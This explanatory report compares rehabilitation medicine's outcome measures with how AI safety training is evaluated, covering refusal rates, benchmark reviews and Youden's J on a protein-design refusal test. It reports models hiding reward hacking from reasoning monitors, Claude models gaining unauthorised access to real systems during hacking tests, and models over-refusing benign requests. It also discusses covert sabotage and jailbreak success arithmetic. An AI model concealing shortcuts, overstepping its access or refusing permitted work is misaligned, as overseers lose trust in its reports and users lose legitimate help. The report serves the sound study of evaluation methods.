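# Outcome measures from rehabilitation medicine as a model for evaluating AI alignment training

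## What rehabilitation scales and AI safety tests each measure

Rehabilitation medicine treats people who have lost some ability to function through illness, injury or age, and it judges a treatment mainly by what the person can do and does in daily life afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies give language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, extra training so that they decline harmful requests or handle them appropriately in some other way. The companies check whether this training worked largely by counting how often the model produces a bad output on a set of test prompts. This report compares how the two fields use scores to judge whether a treatment or training worked, which does not require treating a language model as a patient.

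### Rehabilitation and the levels of functioning

The usual definition of rehabilitation comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose overview page *Rehabilitation* describes it as "a set of interventions designed to optimize functioning and reduce disability" in people with health conditions, in interaction with their environment. WHO's *Rehabilitation* (2024), a set of questions and answers for the public, lists exercise to improve strength and balance after a stroke, training a person with vision loss to use a white cane, and altering an older person's home so that they fall less often. The cane training and the home alterations succeed if the person gets about more safely, even though the cane doesn't improve sight and the alterations don't change the body. Professional and patient define the goals together. Full recovery is the ideal, but often the realistic aim is a return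 to meaningful activities, perhaps with assistive products and in modified surroundings.

WHO's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF, 2001) provides the common vocabulary for rehabilitation outcomes. It replaced a 1980 trial version that treated disability as a consequence of disease. The ICF describes functioning at three levels. *Body functions* are the physiological functions of body systems, including psychological functions, and a problem with them or with a body structure such as a limb is an *impairment*. *Activity* is carrying out a task or action, and difficulty doing so is an *activity limitation*. *Participation* is involvement in a life situation, such as a job, a friendship or a congregation, and a problem with that involvement is a *participation restriction*. *Environmental factors*, which are a person's physical, social and attitudinal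 surroundings, can help or hinder functioning at all three levels.

The ICF is a coding system, not a test. Users choose from more than 1,400 categories in its most detailed version and rate each chosen category from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). For activities and participation, they can separately code what a person can do in a standardised setting and what the person does in their own surroundings. Activities and participation share a single list of nine life areas because WHO found no boundary between them that held across countries and professions, so the two are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest.

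*Perspectives on Disability and Non-Communicable Diseases in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Prynn and Kuper, 2019) illustrates the scheme with a person whose stroke leaves hemiparesis, an impairment that weakens one side of the body. The weakness may make walking difficult, which is an activity limitation, and the difficulty may keep the person from going to church, which is a participation restriction. Whether it does depends partly on whether the person has a walking aid, whether the building is accessible, and whether neighbours stigmatise disability. Suppose the patient gets a stick and can now cross a room, although her muscles are as weak as before. The church then builds a ramp and a neighbour offers her a lift, so she attends every Sunday without walking any better. A clinician who tested only her muscle strength would have recorded no change at either step.

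The levels do affect one another. In *Barriers and enablers to return to work after stroke in Maputo, Mozambique* (2026), 15 of 18 stroke survivors described lasting muscle weakness, impaired hand function and reduced mobility that limited what they could do in their old jobs. One of them, a 39-year-old accountant, struggled at work because she could no longer use her hand properly.

A clinician cannot safely deduce one level from another. WHO's *The ICF* (2024), a short overview, describes two men with spinal cord injuries who both have problems with muscle power and difficulty moving and walking. One faces restrictions in employment and in using public transport because of barriers in transport and building design. The other has no problems with employment, sport or leisure, and the overview attributes this to the education system, technology, building design and his family. The 2001 classification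 adds the case of a person with HIV and no symptoms whom employers turn away, which is a participation problem without an impairment. WHO acknowledges that inferring a restriction from an impairment will often seem reasonable, but advises users to collect data on each level independently and look for causal links afterwards.

### Outcome instruments

An *outcome instrument* is a standard procedure that turns some part of a person's functioning into a score. It may be a timed task, a clinician's rating or a questionnaire that the patient fills in. AAPM&R, the academy of US rehabilitation physicians, sorts common instruments by ICF level. Manual muscle testing measures impairment. An examiner pushes against a limb and grades the resistance. The Timed Up and Go test measures activity. The patient rises from a chair, walks a short distance, turns and sits down again. The Community Integration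 Questionnaire, designed for people with brain injuries, measures participation.

An instrument is *reliable* to the extent that it gives the same result when the person has not changed, whoever does the measuring. It is *valid* to the extent that its score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Two therapists with stopwatches will agree closely on how long the stroke patient takes to get out of her chair and back, but their agreement does not show that the time is related to whether she gets to church.

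Rehabilitation does not always follow its own scheme. AAPM&R advises clinicians to combine instruments to cover all three levels. Its example of a common stroke battery measures everyday tasks with the Barthel Index and a section of the US national reporting system, movement with the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, balance with the Berg scale, and speech and language with the Western Aphasia Battery. None of these instruments measures participation. This gap is a reason not to treat rehabilitation as a finished model for other fields to copy, although one example battery does not establish what clinicians generally do.

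### Safety fine-tuning and the usual test

A language model gains most of its abilities by learning to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a request for a fraudulent email in a bank's name. Developers therefore apply *safety fine-tuning*, which is further training meant to make the model decline or handle harmful requests and behave as intended. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. In another, constitutional AI, the model revises its own responses against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the results.

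The target of this training has changed in recent years. Under the older approach, a model learned which requests to answer and which to refuse. In its system card for GPT-5 (a developer's published report on a model's tests), OpenAI describes a replacement called "safe-completions", which trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows. This approach judges the content of the answer rather than the intent of the user. GPT-5 gave safer answers than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained with the older approach, particularly to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and was substantially more helpful.

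The usual test is simple. A tester assembles a set of prompts, for instance 200 requests for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. The model responds to each. A *scorer*, which is typically another language model with a written rubric and a threshold, labels each response as, say, a refusal or not. The tester then reports a proportion. If *N* prompts receive the labels *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, where a label is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, then

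refusal rate = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*

and 188 refusals in 200 prompts make a refusal rate of 94%. Some prompts are *jailbreaks*, wordings that someone has devised to get round the safety training. For these the tester usually reports an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to which, in the scorer's judgment, the model gave a harmful response. On the same prompts the two rates need not add up to 100%. A model that meets the request for a fraudulent bank email with advice on how to recognise one has neither refused nor produced anything harmful.

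Developers' own reports follow this pattern with variations. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used conversations representative of hard cases in real use, because scores on its earlier standard tests were close to the maximum. A response passes the main metric, "not_unsafe", if it contains nothing that the relevant OpenAI policy disallows, so an excellent answer and a useless one get the same score if both comply. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, because it built the test set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

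The largest developers now report both harmful responses and over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as having a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and a low rate of over-refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of error. It would therefore be unfair to accuse these companies of rewarding a model for refusing everything. They also do not present a clean result as proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states in a later note on its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

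### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Besides the companies' reports, there are many published *benchmarks*, standard tests that let people compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched a preprint library and the main conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. Two team members independently coded ten items and compared their labels. The whole team then divided up the collection, and a second member checked each assignment. They worked in batches and found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210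 to make sure.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only 2 look for unforeseen behaviour. In 166 (79%), the main or only metric is a proportion of binary outcomes, such as whether a response was biased or harmful, or whether an attack succeeded. A mild insult and a usable weapon design can therefore count equally as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. The tests in 143 benchmarks (68%) rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response, although people who use chatbots ask follow-up questions and rephrase requests that did not work the first time.

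Yu and colleagues describe the counts behind these percentages as indicative trends. They stopped sampling once new batches yielded no new patterns, a rule that can make a reviewer fairly confident of having seen the kinds of benchmark that exist, but not of how common each kind is. The sample also includes tests of bias and privacy, so the 79% is not the share of benchmarks that report refusal rates. Even so, each of the three practices would still be in the majority if its percentage were off by ten points.

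A worked example in the review shows how little a refusal rate alone reveals about use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests in two categories, 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate and toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share not refused in each category by the frequency of such requests in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated that roughly 1 query in 100,000 would be a self-harm request that the model did not refuse, compared with 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The calculation makes the strong assumption that test prompts resemble real requests within each category, but without some step of this kind, a refusal rate describes only the prompt set.

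Yu and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call a proxy of a proxy. A benchmark's designers first use a set of prompts to stand in for safety, then use a number to stand in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. In their example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm that users encounter. This is the same problem of validity found in rehabilitation medicine, but AI safety researchers have had much less time to work on it.

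### Two separate literatures

A few AI researchers have made a similar complaint, some of them in medical terms. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes current evaluations as assessing safety by the absence of harmful content, without accounting for the processing that leads to it. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, likens safety benchmarks to counting symptom-free days. Fukui, a psychiatrist, draws on psychiatry's recovery movement, which redefined success as the restoration of meaningful choice. He proposes supplementing safety scores with "autonomy metrics", which would measure a model's capacity for ethical judgment through its own reasoning. The experiments behind the proposal simulate group conversations among models. Their two main indices are based on keywords, and Fukui constructed one of them after seeing the pattern it was used to describe.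 The analogy is useful, but it still needs its own supporting argument.

To illustrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with US teenagers and scored the models' responses with a clinical scale for the competence of therapists who treat young people. That scale rates the practitioner, whereas a rehabilitation scale rates the patient. The practitioner's scale may well suit a chatbot better, and anyone who wants to borrow from rehabilitation has to account for the difference.

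Neither proposal uses the ICF or any rehabilitation instrument, and no one appears to have proposed using them to measure AI systems.

Counts of pain episodes and counts of harmful outputs are both *symptom measures* because they record unwanted signs. *Functional competence* means doing what each situation that arises in use calls for, whether that is helping, declining, asking a question or giving a warning. Can developers tell whether safety training has worked by counting harmful outputs, or do they also need to measure the model's functional competence?

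## Freedom from symptoms and ability to function

A patient is free of a symptom, such as pain, low mood or hearing voices, when it has gone or fallen below an agreed threshold. A patient functions well when they can do, and actually do, what daily life requires at work, at home and with other people. Symptoms and functioning usually improve together, but not always, so a clinician can't simply measure whichever is easier. Similarly, an AI developer may not be able to judge a model's overall conduct by counting its harmful outputs.

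### Pain, depression and schizophrenia

Doctors often cannot remove chronic pain, so many pain programmes try to get patients active again in spite of it. In graded activity, a common method, patients exercise up to a preset quota that rises on schedule, instead of stopping whenever it hurts. Lambeek, van Mechelen and colleagues (2010) tested such a programme in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Integrated Care to Reduce Disability from Chronic Low Back Pain in Working and Private Life*. They assigned 134 Dutch patients on sick leave either to usual care or to graded activity with workplace adjustments. The median time to a lasting return to work was 208 days with usual care and 88 with the programme. After a year, the programme group had also improved more on a questionnaire about everyday function, but the improvement in pain did not differ significantly between the groups.

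Greater pain relief therefore probably does not explain the earlier return to work, although a trial of this size could have missed a small difference in pain. Part of the benefit presumably came from changes to the workplaces rather than to the patients. In the World Health Organization's classification, the programme changed activity, participation and the environment, with little or no extra effect on the impairment.

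Research on depression points the other way. Drug trials usually count a patient as in remission when their score on a symptom scale is low enough, commonly 7 or less on the Hamilton scale. In *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?*, Zimmerman, McGlinchey and colleagues (2006) asked 535 outpatients in treatment for depression how important each of 16 factors was in deciding whether someone was in remission. Patients most often rated three factors very important, ahead of the absence of symptoms: signs of positive mental health such as optimism and self-confidence, feeling like their usual self, and returning to their usual level of functioning.

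Patients in that survey could have valued function highly even if it always returned along with a good symptom score. A later study by Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2012) shows that it does not always return. They interviewed 274 depressed outpatients and found that about half of those who met the Hamilton cut-off for remission did not consider themselves to be in remission. These patients reported more impairment in daily life and a poorer quality of life than those who met the cut-off and did consider themselves in remission. They also had more remaining symptoms, so some of the disagreement arose because patients with mild depression can meet the cut-off. A stricter cut-off would have removed part of the disagreement without anyone measuring function.

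Freedom from symptoms and ability to function separate most clearly in schizophrenia. Robinson, Woerner and colleagues (2004), in *Symptomatic and Functional Recovery From a First Episode of Schizophrenia or Schizoaffective Disorder*, followed 118 patients from their first episode. They estimated that within five years 47.2% achieved remission of symptoms and 25.5% functioned adequately in social life and work for at least two years. Only 13.7% met the criteria for full recovery, which required both together for at least two years. Subtracting these percentages doesn't give the share of patients who met only one criterion, because a patient might have met the two at different times. But many patients lost their symptoms without regaining a stable ordinary life, and some lived fairly ordinary lives while symptoms continued.

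*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Recovery in Schizophrenia* (Jääskeläinen, Juola and colleagues, 2013) covered 50 studies. It counted patients as recovered only if their current symptoms were no worse than mild, their social functioning had also improved, and the improvement in at least one of the two had lasted two years. The median recovery rate was 13.5%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 8.1% to 20.0%. Studies of more recent patients did not find significantly higher rates. Because the review counted only people who met both the symptom and functioning standards, it does not show how many met just one, but it does indicate how far a service could overestimate recovery by looking at symptoms alone.

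Symptoms still matter. *Advancing the Implementation of Patient-Centered Outcomes in Rehabilitation Learning Health Systems* (French, Schliep and colleagues, 2025) criticizes health systems for concentrating on results such as readmissions and infection rates, some of which record only the absence of adverse events. It calls for more attention to outcomes that matter to patients, such as pain, function and quality of life. Pain is a symptom, and patients want relief from it for its own sake as well as for what it stops them doing.

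### From treatment to training

The clinical cases suggest an argument about safety fine-tuning, which one can set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should judge an intervention by the state they intend it to bring about.
2. Developers intend safety fine-tuning to bring about appropriate conduct in use.
3. A low rate of bad outputs on tests does not guarantee appropriate conduct in use, and appropriate conduct in use does not guarantee a low rate.
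4. Developers therefore cannot judge safety fine-tuning by rates of bad outputs alone.

Medicine learned the value of the first premise from a trial of heart drugs. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) tested two of these drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. They first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then gave 755 patients the drug and 743 a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo, so the drugs had killed people even though they succeeded by the measure doctors had been using.

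The premise allows indirect measures if there is evidence that the measure changes along with the intended state under the kind of intervention being evaluated. Doctors reasonably judge a blood pressure drug by blood pressure, because large trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. For the heart drugs, doctors had evidence that extra beats were associated with deaths in untreated patients, and they wrongly assumed that the link would hold under treatment.

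Developers' own accounts support the second premise, at least for ordinary requests. OpenAI trains its models to be as helpful as its safety policy allows, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report over-refusal as an error. These practices would make little sense if the only purpose were to prevent bad outputs. The word "appropriate" leaves unstated whose goals count. In rehabilitation the patient helps decide that, while the people with a stake in a model's conduct are its users and anyone else its outputs affect. The premise is also less secure for some parts of the training. When a developer trains a model not to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the intended state is only that it never gives them.

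The third premise contains two claims, and the second is harder to defend. The first is that a model could have a low rate of bad outputs without behaving appropriately, for example by refusing every request. The second is that a model could behave appropriately without having a low rate of bad outputs. A person can do a job well while in pain because pain is not part of doing the job, but a harmful output is part of a model's conduct. If functional competence means doing what every situation calls for, a perfectly competent model produces no harmful outputs. The second claim is therefore defensible only in weaker forms. A model might be competent in the way a good nurse is, with occasional lapses, or a scorer might mark an appropriate answer as harmful, such as frank advice on overdose risks to someone who is going to take a drug anyway.

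Harmful outputs therefore resemble falls more than pain. A fall is a failure of walking, and someone who walks well seldom falls. But a physiotherapist who knows only that a patient has not fallen all month can't tell whether the patient walked safely or stayed in bed. The comparison with falls thus still supports the conclusion that freedom from symptoms does not show ability to function. It does not require the claim that a patient can function well despite symptoms, which fits AI poorly.

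Even that half is too weak as it stands, because hardly any measure guarantees the state it is meant to indicate, and clinicians still find many such measures useful. The conclusion follows only if models that lack competence show low rates of bad outputs often enough, or with serious enough consequences, that a developer who relied on those rates would make bad decisions. The evidence for this empirical claim concerns two ways a model can have few visible failures without being competent: training may have hidden the failures, or the model may be unable to do the harmful thing.

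### Failures that training hides

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for misconduct, usually with the help of other models. One common form is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend. For example, it might write a program that passes the given tests without solving the problem. Such shortcuts often appear explicitly in the model's written reasoning.

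Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details from the technical report that Google published with the model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

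As a rough calculation, suppose the 26% rise reflects a similar rise in the number of shortcuts, from 100 to 126. The model would mention about 89 of them at the start and about 80 at the end, so the number it takes without comment would rise from 11 to 46, roughly fourfold. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would see a modest improvement, and one who searched for hacking vocabulary would see a large one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

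In a similar run, after Google's developers had removed the reasoning from the grader's view, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The evidence is limited. The effect appeared in one small run, which Google did not use for any production model. The failure was cheating on tasks rather than giving users dangerous help, and the misleading measure was a count of words in the model's reasoning rather than a refusal rate. The result shows that training can reduce the visible sign of a fault while the fault grows, but not how often ordinary safety fine-tuning has this effect.

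Nobody can yet settle that with confidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

A pain clinic would have the same problem if it judged its work by how often patients complained. Some programmes deliberately withhold attention when patients groan, grimace or ask for tablets, so a patient may learn to groan less while hurting as much as ever. Staff can guard against this by also recording how far patients walk and whether they have returned to work, since neither improves just because a patient complains less. Google's researchers did something similar when they examined the solutions as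 well as the reasoning. In both cases, the check is useful because it relies on a measure that the intervention did not directly target.

### Failures beyond a model's ability

A model that lacks the skill to carry out a harmful plan will not carry one out, regardless of what its training has inclined it to do. AI researchers distinguish *capability*, what a model could do if it tried, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. Safety fine-tuning mostly changes propensity, so when a model does little harm because its capability is low, the low harm is real but should not be credited to the training.

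Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of its periodic assessments of the danger from its own models, considers whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging work inside the company. It divides the case for low risk into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm without anyone noticing. Later claims cover how much harm to expect from known misalignment and how likely it is that the company's tests missed severe misalignment. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

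METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the catastrophic risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

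METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. The agreement that risk is low is therefore an informed judgment rather than an independent measurement. The reasons behind it matter more here than the verdict, because two parties can agree that a model has caused no catastrophe and probably won't cause one soon, while one of them doubts that the training is the reason.

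In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR accepted that the evaluations could have missed misaligned reasoning but thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, it based some of its confidence instead on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from use is closer to what rehabilitation clinicians look for, although a model that can do little harm will also avoid major incidents.

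Safety that comes from a model's inability to do harm may not last, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, covers another part of the same August report and examines whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer who reads a low count of harmful actions as proof of good training may expect the next, more capable model to behave equally well, but there is no reason to expect that if the count was low because the old model could not do the harm.

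Rehabilitation has a similar problem. In the first days after a severe stroke, a patient may have no falls only because he cannot stand. His risk of falling rises as he regains strength, so a good physiotherapist trains balance alongside strength instead of treating the absence of falls as success. The comparison fails in one respect, because a patient's growing strength is usually welcome, while some growing abilities in a model, such as skill at evading oversight, are unwelcome no matter how well the model behaves.

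### Rare catastrophes and determined adversaries

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe may find this argument irrelevant. Suppose a model gives excellent advice to 999 people and a workable design for a biological weapon to the next. It would be wrong to average these results and call the model competent. For harms on this scale, the intended state is that the harm does not happen, so by the first premise developers should measure whether it does. Similarly, heart drugs that more than doubled the death rate would have been unacceptable however much they improved patients' daily function.

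Adversaries strengthen the point, because they do not send a model a fair sample of requests. They search for the wording that works. Suppose each attempt to extract dangerous help succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Some attackers learn from each failure and do better than the formula predicts, while others repeat variants of a method that will never work and do worse. A model's usual behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can get from it, and behaving well with ordinary users does not reduce the damage from a successful attack.

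Recent incidents show why developers have to search for severe failures directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models were taking hacking tests and, based on their instructions, believed they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a batch that contained the fourth, which was found later. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected by an initial filter more closely and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

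Measuring typical good conduct would not have turned up four cases in that much text. But dividing four by 481 million does not give the risk in a hacking test, because the search deliberately included a great deal of material unrelated to hacking, where nothing of the sort could have occurred. A failure can be extremely rare across everything a model does and still be common in one kind of situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate set of tests, in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real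 people and organisations.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model passes all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. This follows from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. A model that passes 3,000 prompts could therefore still fail once in every 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 harmful responses to a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests, and a test that misses the situations in which failures occur provides even less assurance.

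The objection is right that absence is the outcome that matters for catastrophic harms, but it doesn't show that a low count on a test establishes absence. Hidden failures and temporary inability are most dangerous with these harms, because a developer may discover the mistake only when the catastrophe happens.

### Adding measures of competence

The argument is only that developers cannot judge training by bad-output rates *alone*, so it supports adding measures of functional competence but not dropping symptom measures. The catastrophic cases are a reason to keep counting bad outputs.

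If a developer averages the two kinds of measure into one score, a gain in helpfulness could offset an increase in dangerous outputs. In the review of schizophrenia studies, patients had to meet separate criteria for symptoms and social functioning. A developer could likewise set a limit on severe harm that good conduct elsewhere cannot offset. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) partly follows this approach by assessing resistance to jailbreaks, including their severity, in one section and the model's tendency to cheat or overreach in another. The drawback of separate limits is that someone has to decide where to set them, and the low recovery rates in schizophrenia partly reflect how demanding it is to meet both criteria.

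The additions also need to address the ways a low count can mislead. To detect hidden failures, a developer can check the finished work and its effects as well as what the model writes about them. To detect inability, the developer can test whether the model could cause the harm if it tried, and repeat the conduct tests whenever that ability changes. Neither check directly measures competence. Measuring it requires situations that call for different responses, so that a model cannot do well by always helping or always holding back. In a hacking exercise, for example, a tester could record whether the model completes the permitted task, stays within its limits, and stops to ask when it is unclear whether a system is part of the exercise.

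Rehabilitation clinicians have found it hard to sustain extra measurement. French and colleagues report that clinicians already have to collect data for administrators and policymakers, much of it of little relevance to patients, and lack the time to add more relevant measures. AI developers can use software to run and score thousands of tests overnight, but writing test situations with a defensible right answer takes human judgment and sometimes professional expertise.

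The balance should also shift with the stakes. In everyday requests about tax, illness or a quarrel with a landlord, lapses are mostly limited and often correctable. Developers would learn most there from measuring how well the model handles the whole range of cases, counting harmful answers as one kind of error among several. For requests about weapons or attacks on infrastructure, developers should prioritize searching for the worst case. Competence measures are still useful there, because a model that blocks every question about pathogens would pass the search but be useless to a hospital laboratory.

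## What a refusal rate leaves out

The simplest test that calls for different responses mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. The model has to decide which requests to refuse, just as a nurse screening new patients has to decide which ones to flag as at risk of falling. The nurse can miss a patient who later falls or flag one who was never in danger, and the model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A nurse who flagged everybody would never miss a patient who falls, but the flags would be useless for telling which patients were at risk.

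In diagnostic testing, *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test detects, which here means the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the test clears, here the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. In 1950 the statistician William Youden proposed an index, now called Youden's *J*, that combines them:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

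For refusals this comes to

*J* = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

*J* is 1 for a model that separates the two kinds perfectly and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, whether it refuses everything, nothing or half of each.

Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts and 60 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 and 5. A ranks first by harmful prompts refused, but it is much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Youden's *J*, which here is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, is 0.38 for A and 0.85 for B.

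That does not settle which model a developer should release, because *J* gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. Harmful requests are usually much rarer than harmless ones, and some do far more damage than others. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and both models behave as they did on the test. Model A would answer 2 harmful requests and refuse 59,940 harmless ones, while Model B would answer 10 and refuse 4,995. Choosing A would prevent 8 harmful answers but add 54,945 refusals of harmless requests, or almost 6,900 for each harmful answer prevented. That many extra refusals would be far too many to prevent a crude joke, but might be justified to prevent a working recipe for a nerve agent.

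An overall refusal rate on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show how often a model makes each of the two errors. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, asked models to screen 200 stand-in sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 94 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 with 89, but the mix of refusals was very different. Sonnet 5 refused 57 toxin sequences and 37 harmless ones, for a *J* of 0.20, while Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, for a *J* of 0.53. Screening is a defensive job, so perhaps neither model should have refused even the toxins.

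### A biology test of 19 models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used *J* to compare models on protein design. It contains 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three, and within each bundle only the target protein changes. One bundle asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a staphylococcal toxin in the *dual-use* version, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful applications. A model that answers the first and refuses the third is probably reacting to the target, since the task is the same. (An unrelated 2026 benchmark by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, also called *RefusalBench*, tests whether models decline to answer when the documents supplied to them are flawed.)

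Each of 19 models received every prompt five times, and panels of other models labelled the 13,389 responses. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 "should-refuse" prompts, which explicitly ask for help in making something more harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. They calculated *J* in two ways. Both subtract the share of benign prompts refused, but one starts from the dual-use prompts and the other from the should-refuse prompts. These are the results for eight of the models:

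| Model | Refused, all 141 prompts | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | *J*, dual-use | *J*, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
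| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but ranked thirteenth on the dual-use *J* because it also refused nearly all the benign prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first on *J*. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. It refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A developer who looked only at refusal rates might have mistaken that change for progress. On the live leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the later Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the benign prompts, down from 77% for Opus 4.7, although two of the three judges had changed by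 then.

*J* depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse, which is disputable here. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds a toxin might neutralise it, so many biologists would think it right to help. If the should-refuse prompts are used instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second because it refused 96% of them, and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to sixteenth because it refused only 11%. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because they consider it harder and more relevant to biosecurity. The right answers are clearer in the should-refuse version, but it has only 15 prompts.

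The comparison with fall screening fails here. A hospital eventually learns which patients fell and can check the nurse's judgments against that. A tester can't learn from any later event whether a model should have answered a question about a toxin, so somebody has to decide that in advance.

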